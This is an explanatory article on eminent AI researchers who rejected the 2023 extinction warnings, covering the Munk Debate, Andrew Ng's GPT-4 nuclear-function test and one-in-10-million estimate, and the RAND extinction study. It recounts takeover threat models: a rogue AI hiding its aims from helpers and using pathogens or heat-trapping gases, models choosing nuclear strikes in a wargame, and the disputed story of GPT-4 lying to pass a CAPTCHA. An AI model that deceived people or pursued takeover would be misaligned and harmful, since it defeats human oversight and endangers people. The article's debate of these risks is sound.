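# Eminent AI Researchers Who Rejected the 2023 Extinction Warnings

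## The 2023 warnings and the researchers who rejected them

In the spring of 2023, several of the best-known researchers in artificial intelligence publicly warned that the technology could cause human extinction. Other researchers, a few of them just as eminent, rejected the warning. Some thought the danger imaginary or remote, and many objected mainly to the attention it received while AI was already causing more ordinary harms. The dispute divided people who had built the field together, including the three scientists who shared the Turing Award for their work on deep learning. Yann LeCun called the warning ridiculous, while Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio were among those who gave it.

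The sudden success of language models set off the dispute. A language model is a program that learns from a huge body of text to predict the next word; its developers then train it further to answer questions and follow instructions. In November 2022 the company OpenAI released ChatGPT, a chatbot that runs on such a model, and in March 2023 it released a stronger model, GPT-4. Chatbots at that time replied and then waited for the next message, whereas an AI agent takes a goal from someone, chooses its own steps, carries them out, checks the results and tries again. An agent booking a trip might find the cheap flight full, switch to a train and move the hotel reservation without further instructions. Much of the argument about extinction depends on the difference between a system's capability, or what it can do when someone sets it a task, and its agency, or its disposition to pursue goals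 over time by choosing its own actions.

### From the pause letter to the extinction statement

In late March, the Future of Life Institute's open letter *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023) asked AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. It pointed out that society had paused other technologies with potentially catastrophic effects and could do so again. More than 1,000 researchers and technology leaders signed, according to Goudarzi (2023) in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*. One of them was Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of neural networks at the Université de Montréal, whose institute, Mila, announced his signature in *Yoshua Bengio joins hundreds of signatories in open letter* (2023).

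Geoffrey Hinton, an emeritus professor at the University of Toronto, left Google in May to speak freely about the risks, the technology news site VentureBeat reported. Hinton had done fundamental work on back-propagation, the procedure that adjusts a neural network's internal connections to reduce its errors. "I'm sounding the alarm," he told a conference that month. MIT Sloan reported that he had long thought computer models were less powerful than the human brain but now saw AI as a fairly imminent "existential threat".

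Later in May, Bengio went further than the pause letter in a blog post called *How Rogue AIs may Arise*. jai, a writer on the Effective Altruism Forum, quotes its definition of a rogue AI as an autonomous system that could behave in ways catastrophically harmful to a large fraction of humanity, and perhaps to the whole species. Bengio said that recent progress had changed his mind about how dangerous superhuman AI would be. He and Hinton were both converts, having only recently come to take extinction seriously.

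On 30 May the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit in San Francisco, published a one-sentence extinction statement: "Mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside other ..." More than 350 people had signed it by that day. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) lists Hinton and Bengio first. It also lists the chief executives of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic (Sam Altman, Demis Hassabis and Dario Amodei), as well as Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig, who wrote the standard textbook on AI. According to the release, no leader of Meta, Facebook's parent company, had signed.

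The short statement gives no date for extinction, doesn't explain how it would happen, and proposes no law. Two people could sign it while disagreeing about nearly everything except that the risk deserved urgent attention. Because the statement didn't include the signatories' reasons, critics had to choose which reasons to argue against, and they chose different ones.

### The dissenters

The dissenters were prominent AI researchers who publicly rejected the 2023 warnings, for whatever reason. Yann LeCun, then chief AI scientist at Meta and a professor at New York University, was mentioned most often. He shared the 2018 Turing Award, often called the Nobel Prize of computing, with Hinton and Bengio for their work on deep learning, the training of neural networks with many layers. According to TIME's 2023 interview *Yann LeCun*, other scientists mocked his ideas about such networks for decades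 before technical breakthroughs proved him right. That history gave him some reason to trust his own judgment when many others disagreed. At a press event in Paris in June 2023, he called the idea that a superintelligent system would take over the world "preposterously ridiculous" (Heikkilä, 2023, *How existential risk became the biggest meme in AI*, *MIT Technology Review*).

Andrew Ng did as much as anyone to bring deep learning into industry and classrooms. SiliconANGLE's *Google Brain founder Andrew Ng says threat of AI causing human extinction* (2023) describes him as a Stanford professor who co-founded the research group Google Brain, later served as chief scientist of the AI group at the Chinese company Baidu, and co-founded the teaching company Coursera. Sam Altman, who signed the extinction statement, was one of his students at Stanford.

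Michael I. Jordan holds posts in statistics and computer science at the University of California, Berkeley. The journal *Science* described him as the most influential computer scientist alive. Machine Learning Street Talk's *Intelligence is collective, not artificial* (2026) repeats that description in introducing an interview with him, and adds that Jordan, a leading figure in machine learning, has never thought of himself as an AI researcher.

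Melanie Mitchell is a professor at the Santa Fe Institute, a centre for complex systems research, where she works on AI and cognitive science. She wrote *Artificial Intelligence: A Guide for Thinking Humans*, a widely read introduction to the field. Kyunghyun Cho, of New York University, did foundational work on machine translation with neural networks that helped lead to the transformer, the design behind ChatGPT. Bengio had been his supervisor. Joelle Pineau was Meta's vice president of AI research and led its fundamental research team, according to MIT Sloan Management Review's *Me, Myself, and AI Episode 908*. Two of the most prominent dissenters therefore worked for the one large AI developer whose leaders did not sign the statement.

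Timnit Gebru and Emily Bender, by contrast, are ethics critics who study the harms AI does at present and object to the attention that extinction gets. Gebru, a computer scientist, co-led Google's AI ethics team until 2020 and later founded the Distributed AI Research Institute. She and Joy Buolamwini had shown that commercial face-analysis programs misclassified dark-skinned women far more often than light-skinned men. Bender is a computational linguist at the University of Washington. Both co-wrote *Stochastic Parrots*, a 2021 paper on the dangers of large language models. At the end of March 2023, they and their co-authors answered the pause letter with their own open letter.

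Other Turing laureates did not share LeCun's view. Martin Hellman, who won the award for cryptography, signed the extinction statement. So did Andrew Barto, who co-wrote the standard textbook on reinforcement learning, the branch of AI in which a system learns by trial and error from rewards. Barto later shared the 2024 Turing Award with his co-author, Richard Sutton. In a 2023 talk called *AI Succession*, Sutton argued that AI would eventually succeed humanity and that people should prepare for this without fearing it. LeCun was not alarmed either, but he expected machines to stay subservient to people, so his prediction contradicts Sutton's.

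### Five claims a dissenter may deny

The same care is needed with the rest. "AI will not wipe us out" is a conclusion, and one can reach it by rejecting any of several claims on which a warning like the one of 30 May usually rests:

1. Superhuman AI is possible.
2. It is near.
3. It would act against people.
4. People could not stop it.
5. The risk deserves priority now.

Bengio himself drew up a similar breakdown in his *FAQ on Catastrophic AI Risks*. He invited experts to give a probability for each of four statements about events that could lead to catastrophe. One statement was that within ten years people will know how to build a superhuman AI at a cost a midsize company can afford.

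The claims have different implications. If superhuman AI is impossible, or if it would never act against anyone, then nobody need fear a rogue machine. Someone who thinks superhuman AI is a century away denies only that the danger is urgent, since an asteroid due in a hundred years is still a threat to human existence. A person can also grant that a rogue AI might one day kill everybody and still think that governments should spend this year on something else. And even if a machine would never act against people on its own, a human being with bad intentions could direct an obedient one to do the harm.

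The table shows each dissenter's views in 2023. A dash means the dissenter took no clear position on that point in the named source.

| Dissenter | Possible | Near | Would act against people | People could not stop it | Priority now | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LeCun | grants | denies | denies | denies | denies | Taylor, 15 June 2023; Griffiths, June 2023 |
| Mitchell | leaves open | denies | denies | denies | denies | Griffiths, June 2023 |
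| Ng | – | – | doubts | doubts | denies | Ng, June 2023 |
| Jordan | – | – | denies | – | – | CGTN, 18 July 2023 |
| Cho | – | – | leaves open | – | denies | VentureBeat, June 2023 |
| Pineau | – | – | – | – | denies | Heikkilä, 19 June 2023 |
| Gebru | – | – | – | – | denies | Open letter of the *Stochastic Parrots* authors, March 2023 |
| Bender | – | – | – | – | denies | Goudarzi, 30 May 2023 |

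Nobody in the table flatly denied that superhuman AI is possible. Taylor (2023), in *Almost half of CEOs fear A.I. could destroy humanity*, reports that LeCun said there was "no question" that machines would eventually outsmart people, though not for many years. Mitchell, in an interview with Griffiths (2023) for the Canadian outlet The Hub, declined to guess what AI would be like in 500 years and limited her denials to the foreseeable future. The common picture of a dispute between believers and unbelievers in thinking machines therefore does not fit the people in it. Fast progress in AI since 2023 also counts directly against only two of the eight, LeCun and Mitchell, and only against their view that superhuman AI was not near.

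The dissenters came closest to agreeing on priority, but here too their reasons differed. Pineau objected to the method. She told Heikkilä that a rational discussion of risk involves multiplying the probability of an outcome by the loss it would cause, and that the people worried about extinction had in effect made the loss infinite. Her arithmetic is right, because any probability above zero then gives an infinite product, and no other problem can compete. But nobody has to set the loss that high. If extinction means the death of about eight billion people, and someone puts its probability at one in a thousand, the expected loss is eight million lives, which is very large but can still be compared with other large losses. The signatories of the extinction statement had themselves placed AI beside pandemics and nuclear war, which is the kind of comparison Pineau wanted. Her objection is much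 stronger against people who refuse to name a probability than against those who name one and defend it.

Cho's dissent was the mildest, and a reader could accept all of it and still assign a fair probability to extinction. In VentureBeat's *Top AI researcher dismisses AI extinction fears, challenges 'hero scientist' narrative*, he said that nuclear weapons, climate change and a potential rogue AI can "of course" be dangerous. He was disappointed that recent US Senate hearings had produced no proposal about the harms and benefits AI was already bringing, including its military use. He also disliked how the press treated Hinton and Bengio as heroes whose word settled things. He said that any forecast of AI risk involves choosing probabilities and deciding how bad each outcome would be, and that both choices are partly subjective. He avoided telling people his own view of AI risk because, he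 said, his authority on it was "not well-calibrated". He thought it would have been ridiculous to write a letter declaring that a rogue AI could never happen.

Ng (2023), *Existential Risk? I Don't Get It!*, is a letter Ng wrote to his readers a week after the extinction statement. In it, he admitted that he struggled to see how AI could pose any meaningful risk of extinction, and said he would consult people who might explain it to him. The table lists his position as "doubts" because he didn't go as far as saying that AI could not cause extinction. He was firmer about priorities, arguing that time regulators spend on keeping AI from launching nuclear weapons by itself, which no nuclear power had publicly considered allowing, is time they do not spend on data privacy or antitrust. By the end of October, he was saying that talk of an existential threat was vastly exaggerated.

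The evidence for Jordan's entry is thin. CGTN's *Expert* (2023), a short item by the Chinese state broadcaster, paraphrases him as saying that smart machines killing all humans is science fiction and that language models are a powerful tool with big limitations, but it does not include his argument. Bender replied to the extinction statement on Twitter the same day. She compared its signatories to the villains in the cartoon *Scooby-Doo*, who dress up as monsters to keep people from noticing what they are doing. In her view, the signatories were distracting people from data theft, wasted energy and the spread of bias. Her comparison implies that the extinction threat is not real, but she did not say in the post which of the claims about it is false.

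### The Munk Debate

LeCun and Mitchell publicly debated most of the five claims. On 22 June 2023, they opposed the motion that "AI research and development poses an existential threat" at the Munk Debates, a Canadian debate series, in Toronto. Bengio spoke for the motion with Max Tegmark, a physicist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology who works on AI and had helped to lead the call for a pause. Rudyard Griffiths, the moderator, interviewed all four beforehand, and the interviews show what each speaker conceded more plainly than a stage debate could. Griffiths used "existential" to mean either the end of human civilization or a setback from which it could never recover, so the motion was somewhat broader than the extinction statement.

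LeCun agreed with his opponents that superhuman AI was possible, and the two sides' views on how soon it might arrive overlapped. Bengio said it might be a few years or decades away. He would worry even if it were twenty years away, he said, because societies are slow to act, as with climate change. He listed LeCun among the experts who thought it could come within a few years, which is hard to reconcile with what LeCun had told reporters in Paris the week before. Mitchell saw no evidence that AI would soon become capable and autonomous enough to replace people across their lives.

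LeCun and Mitchell both denied that AI would act against people, but for very different reasons. Mitchell argued that the systems of the day had no agency or desires. She said the press had misled people about this, and gave as an example the story that GPT-4 had hired a human worker and lied to him to get past a CAPTCHA, a test that websites use to keep out automated programs. When she looked into it, she said, she found that a person had suggested the hiring and typed everything in. LeCun was talking about future systems. He thought they would be far more intelligent than GPT-4 but would still have no wish to dominate anyone, because such wishes come from the evolution of social animals and engineers would leave them out. If language models had become capable agents the following year, that would have greatly weakened Mitchell's argument but not LeCun's.

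LeCun focused mainly on whether people could keep control of AI. He saw making AI safe as "just another engineering problem", like making turbojets safe. Nobody could have explained how to do that in 1930, he argued, because nobody had yet invented the turbojet. He expected engineers to start with systems less intelligent than people, run them in closed environments where they could switch them off, and improve them step by step. If they could not make such machines safe, he said, they would not build them. He gave nuclear-powered cars as an example of a technology that people had dropped because it was too dangerous.

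Two things weaken this argument. First, when LeCun made the turbojet comparison to TIME, the editors added a note that thousands of passengers had died in the trial and error behind modern air safety. An industry can learn from crashes because most people are not on the plane, but no one would be left to learn from a mistake that killed everyone. Second, LeCun told Griffiths that the language models then in use were "intrinsically unsafe", and that if simply enlarging them led to human-level intelligence, the result would be intrinsically unsafe too. He did not believe it would, and he bet that other designs would replace them within five years. He had a safer design in mind, but no one had built it, so he did not know whether it worked. His confidence that people would stay in control therefore depended on a forecast about which kind of AI would succeed. He also assumed that engineers would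 do the safety work, which the extinction statement had called for as a priority.

Tegmark and Bengio based their warnings on more than rogue AI. Tegmark described three ways people could lose. An AI could pursue a goal that conflicts with theirs, or a malicious person could use an obedient AI to kill. Companies, armies and governments that hand their decisions to AI could also outcompete those that do not, until humans are neither in charge nor needed. Bengio thought that if many people had access to a system smarter than humans, someone would almost certainly misuse it.

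LeCun answered the point about misuse by saying that good people are more numerous and better funded than bad ones, and so will have more powerful AI. His evidence was the removal of harmful material from social media, which relies heavily on AI. He told TIME that the share of hate speech Facebook's systems took down automatically had risen from about 25 percent to 95 percent in roughly five years. A society can live with the remaining 5 percent of hate speech, but failing to stop 5 percent of attacks that might each kill millions would be a disaster, so the example does not carry over to the case that worried Bengio. Mitchell thought misuse was the other side's only plausible scenario. She doubted that AI would give people a new and uniquely powerful way to destroy humanity, and she trusted the many layers of institutions and technology in modern societies to absorb a shock.

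Neither LeCun nor Mitchell had a strong answer to Tegmark's point about competition. LeCun's argument about the desire to dominate does not address it, because Tegmark's point does not require a machine with a will of its own. When Griffiths asked Mitchell about a gradual handover of decisions, she said she did not believe it would happen, because people were such a large part of what AI is and would remain so for the near future. Her answer is a claim about timing, so it depends on whether that forecast is right.

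Mitchell was the more emphatic of the two in rejecting extinction risk as a priority. She said talk of extinction could distort how people think about AI and deprive humanity of some of the technology's benefits. She also said it was "great marketing" for a company to say its product could destroy the world.

Before the debate, 67 percent of the audience accepted the motion and 33 percent rejected it. Although 92 percent said they were willing to change their minds, few did. Munk Debates' *Artificial Intelligence Debate* (2023) reports that LeCun and Mitchell won by a swing of three points, which would make the final vote 64 to 36, although a result of 61 to 39 also circulated. The voting system broke down at the end of the evening, so the organisers collected the second vote by email, and it is not known how many people replied. A shift of three or even six points could come simply from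 different people answering. On either count, LeCun and Mitchell won under the house rules, but a clear majority of those who voted still thought that AI posed an existential threat.

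## Demanding a concrete route to extinction

In a letter of June 2023, Andrew Ng promised to ask people who feared extinction how AI would bring it about. He compared the alarm with old panics over novels, elevators and cars, though he conceded that this one had prominent scientists behind it. At the end of October he reported the answers in *Exaggerated Fear of AI Is Causing Real Harm*, published in his company's newsletter, The Batch. Some people were afraid that a bad actor would use AI to make a biological weapon. Others thought AI might wipe out humanity inadvertently, as humans have wiped out other species. Ng found these answers "frustratingly vague and nonspecific". He wrote that he could not prove that AI would never kill everybody, but that he also could not prove that radio waves from Earth would never lead aliens to come and kill us.

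That December, Ng wrote in his *Written Statement of Andrew Ng Before the U.S. Senate AI Insight Forum*, "I don't see any plausible path for AI to lead to human extinction." He had not changed his mind by September 2026, when he told Bloomberg TV that the warnings were "much more science fiction than science", according to *Andrew Ng calls the AI extinction warnings science fiction* (Constantin, 2026).

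His argument comes to this:

1. Nobody has described a credible sequence of events by which AI kills everyone.
2. If extinction by AI were at all likely, somebody could have described one by now.
3. So it is extremely unlikely, and governments can leave it aside.

Ng also supported the conclusion more directly, with an experiment and a number.

### The GPT-4 test

GPT-4 lets a user supply functions, which are programs the model can run while it works on a request. Ng gave it one that would supposedly start a global thermonuclear war. He then told the model to reduce carbon dioxide emissions and mentioned that humans were their biggest cause. He reports in *AI Doomsday Scenarios and How to Guard Against Them*, a letter from the week after the Senate forum, that he tried many versions of the prompt and GPT-4 never called the function. It selected other options, such as a publicity campaign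 about climate change. Ng concluded that the chance of an AI killing everyone by accident, in pursuit of a harmless but badly worded goal, was "vanishingly small".

The test is decent evidence against one old fear, that a machine would destroy the world by taking an innocent instruction literally. GPT-4 evidently understood that someone who wants lower emissions does not want to die. But the result can't support a probability as small as the one Ng drew from it, and he does not say how many trials he ran. A rule of thumb in statistics is that if something never happens in a run of independent trials, its true rate is probably below three divided by the number of trials. A hundred such trials would show only that the rate is probably under 3 percent, and it would take about 30 million to show that it is probably under one in 10 million.

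He also left the model an easy, harmless option. Bengio explains why that matters in *Reasoning through arguments against taking AI safety seriously* (2024). Developers give an AI a goal and a rough description, in ordinary language, of what it must not do. There is no problem if the AI can reach the goal without doing anything forbidden. But when it is hard to do both, a capable system will tend to find an interpretation of the rule that fits its wording and defeats its purpose, as corporate lawyers do. GPT-4 lost nothing by choosing a publicity campaign, and nobody checked whether emissions fell. A harder test would have rewarded the model for real reductions and removed the harmless options one by one.

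In a different set-up, GPT-4 sometimes launched full-scale nuclear strikes. Dazed's *AI chatbots are worryingly enthusiastic about nuclear war* describes the study, in which language models played national leaders and chose in each round from 27 actions, ranging from trade agreements to nuclear attack. The version that gave the most startling reasons for its choices was a base model, without the safety training that Ng's model had received. This supports the training, but it also means that the restraint Ng saw came from how OpenAI had prepared one product. A later model with different training, more ability and longer tasks needs its own test. Tests of this sort also do not cover a person who wants to kill people. Ng himself named deliberate misuse, above all to make biological weapons, as the main doomsday risk that deserved more study.

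### One in 10 million

The number comes from the Senate statement. Ng imagined one way in which AI might take over and estimated the odds of each step during the next 100 years:

- A leading AI system goes rogue and adopts a goal that involves wiping out humanity: less than 1 in 1,000.
- The other leading AI systems fail to notice it and stop it: less than 1 in 100.
- The rogue system gains the means to kill everyone, perhaps by manipulating people who control nuclear weapons: less than 1 in 100.

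Multiplying these together gives one in 10 million. Ng pointed out that, at that rate, one would expect to wait a billion years for the event. He called the calculation hypothetical, admitted that its assumptions were debatable and offered it mainly to show how such an estimate might be made. Writers citing the figure have since tended to omit these qualifications. Constantin, for example, reports it simply as Ng's odds of AI causing human extinction, although it covers only a takeover by a rogue system.

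If Ng's estimate were right, it would do much to justify his conclusion. In *Big Bang, Low Bar*, the philosopher Huw Price (2023) argues that the worse a possible disaster is, the less likely it must be before anyone may ignore it. He suggests the rate of serious accidents in commercial aviation, about one in 10 million flights, as a very crude upper limit on the risk people should accept from AI that threatens the species. Ng's estimate just meets that limit. But Price also notes that reassuring estimates can be badly wrong. NASA's managers said they aimed for a 1 in 100,000 risk of losing a space shuttle, while the engineers whom the physicist Richard Feynman consulted after the *Challenger* disaster put the risk at about 1 in 100.

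To see how much confidence Ng's figure requires, suppose that extinction needs five independent conditions: someone builds an AI far more capable than people this century, it acts against people, nobody stops it, it obtains the means to kill everyone, and it carries on until no one is left. For the total probability to be one in 10 million, the five must average about 4 percent each. An ordinary sceptic might guess that, but several dissenters grant some of the conditions. LeCun, for example, expected machines to outsmart people eventually. If that is close to certain within the century, the other four conditions must average 1.8 percent. If there is also a one in ten chance that such a machine acts against people, the remaining three must average 1 percent.

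Most of what the other dissenters have said does not support numbers that low. Mitchell spoke only of the foreseeable future, not a whole century, and Cho gave no estimate. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and long-standing critic of language models, thought the extinction threat overblown, but he could imagine AI-made deception escalating into nuclear war. In a June 2023 interview, published by Briefly as *Human extinction threat 'overblown' says AI sage Marcus*, he said, "Extinction? I don't know," which is too uncertain an answer to support an estimate of one in 10 million.

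Multiplying the steps' probabilities is also unsafe, because the steps may share a cause. The rogue system and the systems meant to catch it would probably be trained in similar ways, so whatever corrupted one could corrupt the others. Suppose there is a 1 in 10 chance that AI comes to outstrip everyone who oversees it, and that three steps can happen only if it does, each then having an independent 1 in 10 chance. Each step's overall chance is 1 in 100, and multiplying the three gives 1 in a million. The true chance of all three happening is 1 in 10,000, a hundred times as high. As a partial remedy, Bengio suggested in his 2023 FAQ averaging the product over many possible sets of values instead of multiplying one set of best guesses.

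Even a perfect multiplication leaves out the chance that the reasoning behind it is wrong. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, worked out what this does to very small estimates. Let X be the catastrophe and A the event that the argument is sound. Then

P(X) = P(X | A) × P(A) + P(X | not A) × P(not A).

An expert who calculates a risk gives only P(X | A), the probability of catastrophe if the argument holds. If Ng has a 90 percent chance of being right about how such a takeover would go, and the risk is 1 in 1,000 otherwise, the total is about 1 in 10,000. That is a thousand times his figure, and nearly all of it comes from the cases in which he is wrong. To keep the total within twice his figure, the chance of a flaw in his argument would have to be no more than 1 in 10,000. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that between one and ten biomedical papers in every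 thousand would be retracted if all journals received as much scrutiny as the top ones. Ng's calculation was half a page long and had no such review.

Carlsmith (2022), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, used Ng's method with different inputs. He broke the danger into premises, multiplied their probabilities, and arrived at about 5 percent by 2070, half a million times Ng's number. When he tried low and high values for the premises, the result ranged from about 1 to 40 percent. His outcome is broader than Ng's because it includes people permanently losing control without dying out, but that alone would hardly explain so wide a gap.

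### Whether anyone has described a route

Marcus has since made a narrower argument than Ng's. In September 2026 Jacob Coxon, who had just left Anthropic, warned on television that humans might not be here in five years. Marcus (2026) replied in *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans* that even if machines were superintelligent, were trying to take over and could not be unplugged, someone would still have to explain how this would lead to the death of every human being. He said he had never seen anyone explain it with any sophistication. The best attempt he knew was Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, and he found its account of the killing weak and unconvincing.

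A team at RAND, an American research institute known for its work on nuclear strategy, had already tried to fill in that step. Michael Vermeer, who led the team, describes the work in Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?* (2025). The team started from the hypothesis that nobody can describe a scenario in which AI is conclusively an extinction threat, then tried to find such a scenario. They asked only whether an AI could succeed in killing everyone, not whether it would try.

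Nuclear weapons would probably not cause human extinction. Even if an AI fired all of the roughly 12,000 warheads, people are so numerous and spread out that some would survive the blasts, the fallout and the nuclear winter. A disease that killed 99.99 percent of humanity would leave more than 800,000 people, and a few thousand might be enough to revive the species. But the team thought that a combination of engineered pathogens could probably kill close to 100 percent. The AI would then have to reach the communities that had isolated themselves. It might also overheat the planet with industrial gases that trap far more heat than carbon dioxide and stay in the atmosphere for hundreds or thousands of years. A few hundred megatons, less than the mass of plastic that people make each year, would make the whole Earth uninhabitable.

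Vermeer's team judged all this immensely difficult but not impossible. The AI would need to have extinction as an objective, control the physical systems involved, get people to help while hiding what it was doing, and keep running after society had collapsed. The team concluded that none of the scenarios could happen by accident, which counts against the story of inadvertent extinction that Ng had heard. But someone might build an AI with all four capacities without intending to.

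So critics can no longer correctly say that nobody has named a physical means. Marcus could fairly answer that a list of lethal gases does not explain how a machine would get the factories to make them, so the gap he identified is smaller but remains. The pathogen route is the best developed. Bengio points out in his 2024 essay that armies have mostly avoided germ weapons because a disease can turn on the side that releases it, and that this would not deter a rogue AI intent on eliminating humanity.

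Ng doubted that AI would help much with such weapons. He argued that an attack takes planning, experiments, manufacture and release, so if AI speeds up a step that makes up 10 percent of the work, at least 90 percent remains. This is correct about total effort, but that 10 percent may be the part that stops most people from succeeding. In *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk*, Brent and McKelvey (2025) argue that safety assessments have relied too much on tacit knowledge, the hands-on skill that supposedly can't be learned from text. One of their cases is a Norwegian ultranationalist who carried out complex chemical syntheses to build a bomb. Their evidence concerns whether AI makes an attack more likely, and even a terrible attack could leave most of humanity alive.

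*Yes RAND, AI Could Really Cause Human Extinction*, a reply from the Existential Risk Observatory, objects that the RAND team started with how an AI could kill everyone instead of how it could take control. Conquerors seldom kill everyone in the territory they want. The Netherlands, a country of nine million, surrendered in 1940 after the bombing of Rotterdam killed 1,150 people. An AI might likewise need to defeat only a few people, and once in control it could kill the rest by any means and over any length of time. One reader fairly commented that the reply would have benefited from a concrete example of its own. The Dutch surrendered to an army that was already in their country, and most of them survived the occupation, so the comparison does more to explain how an AI could take control than why everybody would then die.

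### Whether a real danger would come with a description

People who fear superhuman AI often answer the demand for a route with a chess analogy. An ordinary player can be almost sure of losing to a world champion without knowing which moves will do it, because anyone who could foresee the moves would be as good as the champion. The Existential Risk Observatory makes the same complaint about RAND, whose researchers were trying to predict the plans of something vastly smarter than themselves. Bengio instead cites the European invasion of the Americas, which was catastrophic for the side with far weaker technology.

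The chess comparison does show that one can expect a defeat without being able to say how it will happen. But it assumes that both sides start with equal resources. A champion left with only a king cannot beat a beginner who still has a queen, and a very clever program with no money, helpers or access to machinery may be similarly placed. How much an AI would need to begin with is a factual question, which work like RAND's can help to answer. Chess also has only one kind of defeat, whereas people could lose control of their future and still survive. The comparison is therefore a better reply to Ng, who asked how AI would cause extinction, than to Marcus, who doubts that extinction would be the result.

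Häggström (2026), in *Against radical skepticism about future technologies*, responds to an argument similar to Ng's demand. The philosopher Anandi Hattiangadi had argued that there is no rational basis for worrying about machines smarter than people, because nobody can state exactly what operations a machine would perform to build one. Häggström replies that this reasoning would rule out concern about any technology that does not yet exist. On 11 September 1933 the physicist Ernest Rutherford dismissed the idea of drawing power from atoms as "moonshine", and the next day Leo Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction. Anyone who asked for a route to the atomic bomb on 11 September would have received no useful answer, but would have been wrong to conclude that no bomb was coming.

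Ng could answer with his own list of technologies that people wrongly expected to cause disaster. Both kinds of example are easy to find, and together they considerably weaken his second premise. Before a technology exists, people usually cannot explain in detail how it would cause a disaster, whether or not the disaster is really possible. The lack of an explanation therefore does little to distinguish real dangers from imaginary ones.

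### Who has to supply the evidence

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton whom Ng cited in his Senate statement, draw a different conclusion from the missing details. *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (Narayanan and Kapoor, 2024) argues that nobody has grounds for any particular estimate of the risk. Insurers can estimate the risk of a car crash from past crashes, but there are no past cases of extinction by AI. Astronomers can estimate the odds of a large asteroid strike because they understand the physics and have seen many small ones, but no comparable theory exists for AI. Forecasters are left with personal judgment, which varies widely. In a forecasting tournament held in 2022, the median estimate of extinction from AI by 2100 was 3 percent among AI experts and 0.38 percent among people with a strong record of forecasting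 other events.

A forecaster's good record doesn't help much here either. Narayanan and Kapoor imagine two forecasters who both know the true probability of every event, but one never gives a forecast below 1 percent. Under a standard scoring rule, it would take roughly a hundred million forecasts to tell from the scores which was better. A forecaster could therefore exaggerate rare dangers for a whole career without anyone being able to detect it.

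All of this also applies to Ng's figure of one in 10 million, which has no past cases, theory or track record to support it. Narayanan and Kapoor's remarks do not suggest a risk that small. When the head of a US agency called herself an optimist because she put the risk at 15 percent, they said this was about a thousand times too high for the label. By that standard, an optimist's estimate could be as high as about 0.015 percent, which is 1,500 times Ng's figure.

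However, they leave aside the possibility that estimates of the risk are too low. Governments use high estimates to justify limits on people's freedom, they say, so those who want such limits have to justify the estimates. They also assert that restricting AI development would probably increase the risk. Aryeh Englander, commenting on the essay in the newsletter that published it, AI Snake Oil, asked whether the uncertainty applied in both directions. If nobody can estimate the risk, nobody can be confident that a restriction would raise it.

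Bengio and Price put the burden of proof on those who dismiss the risk. Bengio agrees that no one has a quantitative model of AI's future and that polls of experts cannot settle policy. Given the stakes, he wants very strong evidence before anyone concludes that there is nothing to worry about. He also rejects the comparison with Pascal's wager, the argument that even a minute chance of an infinite loss should govern what we do, because a December 2023 survey of AI researchers found a median estimate of 5 percent. Narayanan and Kapoor would reasonably call that figure a guess, but the comparison with Pascal works only if the probability is minute, and by their own argument they cannot know that it is.

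The dispute over the burden of proof seems easier to resolve when it concerns particular policies. A government that wants to stop AI development should be able to explain in some detail what it fears, but a much less detailed explanation would justify funding research into the danger. Two proposals do not require anyone to have found a route to extinction first. Ng asked the Senate to fund government agencies to list the possible catastrophes and estimate the odds of each, and Narayanan and Kapoor favour measures that would be worth having even if the risk were negligible.

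The demand for a route is a stronger objection to some warnings than to others. It is strong against a short deadline like Coxon's, because a disaster due in five years would have to rely largely on laboratories, factories and machines that already exist or soon will, and someone should be able to say which. In 1933 nobody could describe an atomic bomb, but by August 1939 Szilard and Albert Einstein could explain to President Roosevelt why one might be possible. The demand is also a strong objection to near-certainty. Ord and colleagues note that allowing for a mistaken argument lowers very high estimates just as it raises very low ones, and a person who is 99 percent sure that everyone will die has to rule out many outcomes in which some people live. Marcus's doubt holds up best, because killing everyone is harder than taking control, so extinction must be less likely than takeover. How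 much less likely depends on whether a machine in control would have any reason to kill everyone.

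## Whether the warners had left their field

The extinction statement gave no reasons, so much of its force came from who had signed it. By September 2026 people were still using those names as an argument. Senator Bernie Sanders told the BBC's *Newsnight* that you would have to be a "moron" not to listen when the experts themselves say such things, and he pointed to Hinton. Ball (2026), in *Apocalyptic AI fantasies are a stupid, annoying distraction from its real problems*, replied that Hinton, who won a Nobel Prize in 2024, also makes claims about AI and consciousness that drive cognitive scientists to despair. Ball, a science writer, has the same complaint about optimists such as Demis Hassabis, another Nobel laureate, whose forecast that AI could eliminate all disease in a decade or so dismays people who develop drugs.

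Such complaints rest on the argument that an expert's word deserves special weight only on questions in the expert's own field. Whether AI will cause extinction depends on how companies build and run their systems, and on computer security, war, politics and biology. On this view, Hinton and Bengio are authorities on deep learning but not on these subjects, so their fame should not give their warning more weight than the same argument would have coming from a stranger.

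### Four critics

Kyunghyun Cho made the gentlest version of the argument in June 2023. He had studied under or worked with Hinton, Bengio and LeCun, and he told VentureBeat that he had immense respect for all of them. But he objected to the "hero scientist" picture of research. Nobody, he said, has ever stayed in a laboratory for 20 years and come out with human-level AI. Thousands of people built machine learning over decades, yet the open letters always put Hinton and Bengio at the top. He saw the two as individuals with opinions, like himself. His complaint about credit is fair, but a person can get too much credit for past work and still be right about the future, and Cho did not claim otherwise.

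Michael Jordan was much harsher. In *Michael I. Jordan on AI*, an interview for the French newspaper *Libération*, Cerf (2026) asked him why Hinton and Bengio were amplifying the warnings. Jordan said Bengio was "a little different" because his work bears directly on safety, but that Hinton had never created a company that offers "real services for real people". As Jordan summarised it, Hinton's argument is that we have worked out how the brain works, can reproduce it in silicon and copy it as often as we like, and that combining what the copies learn produces a kind of exponential growth that ends in superintelligence. "None of the steps in this argument is credible," Jordan said. He was just as critical of the young laboratory staff who talk about extinction, saying that many come from philosophy or the humanities and "they don't do engineering work".

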